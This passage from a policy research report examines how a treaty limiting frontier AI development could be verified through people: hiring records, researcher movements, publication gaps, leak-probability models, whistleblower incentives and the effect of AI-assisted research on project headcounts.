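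Individual postings can reveal more. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 OpenAI roles for a consumer device, including one for camera software for a portable, battery-powered product. They inferred that OpenAI was building a small device with a camera and its own AI chip. Some postings also gave hints about training. Anthropic was hiring people to build realistic simulated settings in which models could practise long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop reinforcement learning with simulators and self-play, in which a model practises against itself. An inspector could use such details to choose interview questions.

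The main caveat is that postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. The number of hires per posting also varies, and a rough formula shows how much this matters:

hires per month ≈ (open roles / months a role stays open) × hires per role

Suppose a lab has 50 research roles open and each stays open for two months. If every posting leads to one hire, the lab adds 25 researchers a month. If half the postings lead to no hires and the rest lead to one each, it adds about 12. If every posting leads to three hires, it adds 75.

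Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, most recently updated on 25 November 2026. Unlike a single count of vacancies, daily records let an analyst see how long postings stay open and compare a sudden increase with the company's normal pattern. But a posting may disappear either because the company filled the job or because it gave up. The archive also covers two companies that are already closely watched. A new entrant would have no earlier record to compare with, and verifiers would not know in advance whose vacancies to save.

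Records of people changing jobs come closer to what verifiers need. Fortune (2025) described a study by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either company. If an investor can measure these moves, a verification agency could too, at least for people who don't hide where they work.

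### False alarms and misses

Sales and product hiring is the most likely cause of false alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic hire salespeople because they already have strong models to sell, and DeepSeek's September openings included no research posts. General growth in the industry makes individual surges harder to notice. 新浪财经 cites a recruitment report for the first four months of 2026, in which AI's share of jobs in China's "new economy" industries rose from under 3% to 22%. Some employers have also kept advertising jobs they were not filling, as Bernard describes in *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*.

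False alarms would probably outnumber real ones because so few companies are trying to reach the frontier. Suppose 200 companies greatly increase their AI hiring in a year and five of them are building a frontier-class model. A test that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 10% of the others would produce about 20 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be right. Verifiers could reduce false alarms by counting only recruits who had worked on large training runs. This narrower test would have caught xAI and Meta's new lab, but not DeepSeek, which hired beginners and trained them.

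DeepSeek also shows how a lab can start without a visible hiring surge. High-Flyer lent it staff, so nobody watching AI companies would have seen an engineer change employers. Zuckerberg's memo said that Meta's new lab would also draw several people from the company's existing AI teams. Someone watching for a surge would have missed Moonshot for different reasons. It recruited many people through friends, which needs no advertisement, and its staff did not grow in the months around K3's release.

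These cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and they are all famous. Companies that recruited well-known researchers and then produced nothing are easy to forget, so hiring is probably a weaker predictor of success than it appears from xAI and Meta.

### If a state hid the recruiting

A government that broke a treaty would not announce whom it had recruited, so verifiers would have to look for what was missing, such as papers from researchers who had stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar absence in 1942. Papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

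Silence is common, though, so a verifier has to know how often it happens by chance. If a researcher publishes λ papers a year on average, at random times, the chance of a year without any is

P(no papers) = e^(−λ)

Someone who averages three papers a year has a 5% chance of publishing nothing in a given year. An agency watching 1,000 such people would therefore find about 50 each year who published nothing. If four regular co-authors stopped publishing independently of one another, the chance of all four publishing nothing in the same year would be about six in a million. But these gaps often aren't independent, because four colleagues who join OpenAI or Anthropic together may also stop publishing.

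A researcher who stops publishing is therefore a better warning sign at a lab where publishing is normal, such as DeepSeek. Even there, people join and leave, as DeepSeek's two author lists from 2026 show. A secret project that took a few people from each of several labs would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary turnover.

Public profiles are easier to falsify. Fortune could list xAI's early staff only because they had chosen to announce their new jobs. Deleting a profile may attract attention, but outdated profiles are too common to arouse suspicion, so a careful government would tell its recruits to leave theirs unchanged or to name a harmless employer.

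Groups that move together are harder to disguise, because a lab notices when half a team resigns. But such moves are common in business. Seven of Meta's 11 named recruits had worked at OpenAI, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff at once. It would be suspicious if a group of experienced people left together and did not turn up at any known employer.

A government could avoid even this by taking over an existing lab and keeping its staff in place, or by training new graduates who had no publications or profiles worth watching. The second route would take longer, since DeepSeek needed two years from its first recruits to V3. Both routes would still need people to build and run a large data centre, and that work can reveal the site's location, as the cases of Memphis and Ulanqab show.

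## What the cases imply for the human trail

The lean labs' record means that verifiers have more people to watch and that each project needs fewer people, both of which make people-based verification harder. A list of a few hundred known experts would have missed nearly everyone at DeepSeek, so verifiers would have to follow at least thousands of people. A secret project that only repeated known methods could need just a few dozen people and would have a good chance of staying hidden. A project that tried to advance the frontier would be much easier to expose because it would need more people for longer.

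### How many people to watch

The 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives five estimates, each for a broader group.

| Group | Estimate | Basis | Lean-lab evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Luan's answer of under 150 | xAI and Meta caught up by hiring veterans |
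| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models | DeepSeek trained its own experts |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance | DeepSeek and Moonshot hired recent graduates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies | None |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of a model-sharing site, 4.8 million students of one online course | None |

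The two smallest estimates are less reliable than they look. The first rests mainly on one interview. For the second, the treaty's drafters added up the contributors to six models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They raised the total to 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their contributors to be counted. But contributor lists can include people who know little about training. About a quarter of the people listed for V3 worked only on annotation or business.

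Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, later called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. That judgement is based on the same figures, so it does not confirm them.

The number of people who know how to train near-frontier models depends on whom verifiers want to count. The rapid recoveries of xAI and Meta after they hired veterans suggest that hundreds of people could lead a frontier project tomorrow. Thousands have done the work at nearly that level, including people trained at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax whom a list made in 2022 would have left out. DeepSeek's hiring of new graduates suggests that tens of thousands could learn within a couple of years. None of the cases supports a figure in the millions, since even the internet training runs depended on a few experts.

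A list of 5,000 is a sensible starting point, but it would soon be out of date. Judging by its author lists, DeepSeek's technical staff alone grew by a factor of about 2.5 between May 2024 and April 2026.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose n people know about a secret project, and each has the same probability p of revealing it before it is finished. If they act independently, the project stays secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so

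chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of exposure is 26% for 30 people, about the size of DeepSeek's probable core team; 78% for 150, the number who did the technical work on V3; and 95% for 300, roughly Moonshot's whole staff. It passes 50% at 69 people.

The model counts everyone who knows about the project, including guards, electricians, officials and perhaps spouses. With a core team of 30, 100 people could easily know, which raises the chance of exposure to 63%.

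The value of p matters as much as the headcount, but there is little evidence about it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
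| PRISM, an American internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

All of these rates are far below the 1% used above. At the highest, a project of 300 people would have a 14% chance of exposure over two years, and a project of 30 people would have a 1.5% chance.

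But these rates are probably too low for a secret AI project. Grimes deliberately counted too many people, including every employee of the agency that ran PRISM. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, the rate would be 30 times higher. Counting only the 28 FBI analysts who did the discredited hair comparisons gives a rate of 0.44% a year, or nearly 1% over two years, although the whistleblower exposed problems well beyond that group.

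Such a table is also biased in the other direction, because it cannot include secrets that never came out. A p of 1% over a two-year project is therefore possible, but probably towards the high end for a state that takes secrecy seriously.

### Loyalty, coercion and compartments

People on the same project share managers, working conditions and fears, so they do not decide independently whether to talk. The table shows how the result changes under some assumed values.

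| Assumption | 30 people | 150 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, p = 1% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| Shared loyalty: p is either 0.1% or 1.9% for everyone, with equal chance | 23% | 54% | 63% |
| Coercion cuts p to 0.2% | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| Compartments: a tenth know the purpose (p = 1%), the rest see fragments (p = 0.1%) | 6% | 25% | 44% |

Shared loyalty has little effect on the chance of a leak in a small project but a large effect in a big one. Even if the average p is still 1%, 300 people in a loyal project are unlikely to produce a leak, while 150 in a discontented one are nearly certain to. A verifier should therefore be less confident that a large project will leak than the independent model implies.

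A government can also choose whom it lets into the project. Suppose ten of 150 people each have a 10% chance of talking and the other 140 each have a 0.36% chance. The average is again 1%, and the project has a 79% chance of exposure. If the government uses security checks to replace those ten with people as reliable as the rest, the chance of exposure falls to 42%.

Coercion has a similar effect. If threats cut p to a fifth, a project of 150 is as safe as one of 30 was before. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that at least 87% of its 30 whistleblowers apparently acted for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Some people evidently speak up even when doing so is dangerous. But the sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it leaves out everyone whom threats had silenced. Only 13% reported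 anonymously, which suggests that most expected some legal or public protection that an engineer in a police state would not have.

Harsh treatment can also backfire. Grimes notes that if a conspiracy started removing its own members, the rest would probably panic, raising p.

Compartmentalization works by keeping most of the staff ignorant. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The public did not learn the secret until 1945, but Klaus Fuchs and a few others with detailed knowledge had already passed designs to the Soviet Union. The project is a better precedent for a treaty than Grimes's scandals, since a rival government needs only one good informant and will look for one.

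An AI project would be harder to divide into compartments than the table assumes, because its systems engineers have to know the scale of the training and a team of 30 could hardly hide its purpose from 27 of its members. Compartments would mainly help a large project hide its purpose from its builders, guards and annotators.

### Repeating known methods or advancing them

A project that repeats known methods mostly needs engineers to run the cluster, prepare the data and do the post-training. It needs few researchers with original ideas. Marin's ten employees were managing a run three-quarters the size of V3's, and V3's pretraining took less than two months. Such a project would still break the draft treaty, which bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute V3 used.

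A project that aims to go beyond released models needs engineers, as well as researchers who can think of new methods, test them and judge which will work at a larger scale. DeepSeek had about 270 researchers and engineers by the time of V4 and was still months behind the frontier.

The difference in exposure is larger than the difference in headcount because a project that advances the frontier also takes longer than one that repeats a known recipe. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, 50 people who repeat a known recipe in six months have a 12% chance of exposure, while 300 people who spend three years advancing the frontier have a 99% chance.

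Some of the research could be nearly invisible, however. Barnett checked the hardware used in the papers that introduced 36 pretraining methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The researchers who invented the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

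The draft treaty would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A few researchers could therefore develop new methods on hardware that inspectors would have no reason to visit. Five people working for two years would have only a 5% chance of exposure, even if p were 1%.

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, not failed attempts or later tests at a larger scale. The hardware needed has also roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. The treaty's drafters think inspectors could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of under 100 to be quite difficult to find. But researchers short of chips would find ways to use fewer.

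An advancing project would therefore probably have two phases. A few researchers could work on new methods for years with little risk of detection. The risk would rise sharply when the project scaled up, because it would then have to bring in thousands of chips and the people to run them. Verifiers would have their best chance of hearing about the project at that stage.

Even the second phase might need few people to look after the hardware. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over about 130 small hidden sites. Keeping the equipment running would take at least one or two full-time technicians. One person might manage if the sites were close together, but the sites would then add as much load as thousands of households to one part of the electricity grid. Spreading them out would hide the load, but more people would have to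 know about the run.

### AI systems in place of researchers

If AI systems do more of the research, a project needs fewer people. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI.

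Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 at constant computing power, gives a rough idea of what this means for staffing. If AI raised the pace 1.8-fold, it had the same effect as multiplying the research staff by

1.8^(1 / 0.55) ≈ 2.9

If AI accounts for only half of the speed-up, the multiple is 2.1. A project that would once have needed 150 people could then be done with about 50 to 70. If p is 1%, its chance of exposure would fall from 78% to between 40% and 50%.

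The real saving for a secret project would probably be smaller today. Anthropic's researchers use its strongest internal models, while a secret project without access to them would have to steal one or use an open-weight model that is months behind. AI also does not replace the technicians, guards and officials who would know about a hidden data centre. But Claude's share of the work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an estimate based on 2026 could soon be far too low.

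Scher thinks that AI systems may do most or all AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, and a list of experts would lose most of its value. Scher also sees an advantage for verifiers, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Controlling chips would matter more in that case. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a forecasting group's proposal for further research, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow AI-driven progress about sixfold (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects the United States and China to be able to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI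 rapidly improves itself. The group's members disagreed about secret projects and remain very uncertain. Their calculation also concerns a project meant to race far ahead, and reproducing today's models would take far less time.

### The case for relying on people

The best argument for people-based verification is that searches for chips leave gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. It expects investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. V3 was trained on only 2,048 chips. The paper also concludes that verifiers could not completely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 chips, and recommends whistleblower programmes as a complement.

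Physical inspections have a similar limit. The study of hidden sites finds that fewer than 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out, would usually find at least one site within two years. But they might miss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro and possibly what Moonshot used for K3. A tip from an insider could be the only warning of a run that size.

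Methods that rely on people are also ready to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year, while many ways of checking what chips are doing still need years of development. Scher listed 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and judged that whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be most effective against secret projects.

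Governments can raise p as well as lower it. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any contract that forbids them to report a violation. Its drafters also expect some people inside a secret project to be afraid of what they are building, which would give them a moral reason to talk. Paying whistleblowers is more awkward because it could look like a reward for betraying their country.

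Governments can also give experts a reason not to join a secret project. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and the draft treaty cites it as a precedent for tracking where AI researchers work. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A secret project would then have fewer places to find experienced recruits, though the government running it could exempt its own staff from the ban.

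Inspectors could also work inside well-known labs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad access to the leading labs' buildings, and read-only access to their messages, code and records of computing use. This would make it hard for a government to secretly take over an existing lab, but the inspectors would not have found a hedge fund such as High-Flyer.

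### The case against

A longer watch list produces many more false alarms. Suppose a secret project employs 30 people, all of them on the list, and that interviews flag 80% of them and 5% of innocent people. With 5,000 people on the list, about one in 11 of those flagged would be involved. With 70,000, it would be one in 147. The interviews would be manageable, since 175 inspectors could question 70,000 people a year if each did two interviews a day. Investigating the 3,500 people flagged, nearly all of them innocent, would be harder.

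Better lie detectors would help, and AI Futures Project wants to speed up their development. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, but as Scher points out, scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. A project staffed by new graduates or hedge fund engineers could also avoid the interviews, because its people would not be on the list.

Whistleblowing is more dangerous in a small team. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes a way for people to report wrongdoing and still be able to deny having done so. Such denial is easier in a company with thousands of employees than in a project with 30, where the security service could question everyone.

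Nuclear verifiers already face this problem. The US National Academies concluded in 2005 that information from people was the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material. They also noted that maintaining one takes few people, which limits the opportunities to detect it. An AI project needs more people than a storage site because someone has to train the model, but lean labs and AI research tools have narrowed the difference.

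The method also works better in some countries than in others. A government that controls the press, monitors private messages and can punish relatives will have a lower p than one that cannot. If p is 1% in one country and 0.2% in another, a project of 150 people has a 78% chance of exposure in the first and 26% in the second. The more open country could reasonably consider the bargain unfair. The draft treaty could make this worse by allowing a researcher's home government to oversee interviews. Oversight protects the researcher from misconduct by foreign inspectors, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of their own government.

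AI may make spying easier or harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure, so human sources will matter more. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will meet their contacts.

These objections apply most to a small project that copies existing models, and much less to one that employs hundreds of people for years. People-based verification is therefore worth having, because it is cheap to start and works better against large projects, but a treaty could not safely depend on it to stop small ones. Even a state that might escape detection would have to consider the penalty for being caught. A 26% chance of exposure could deter a government that expected sanctions or an attack on its data centres, but not one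 that thought the project would decide a war.

A tip also has to lead to an inspection. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China must unanimously approve any inspection of a suspected site. Unless the final text changed that rule, either government could block an inspection on its own territory, even if many of its engineers had come forward.
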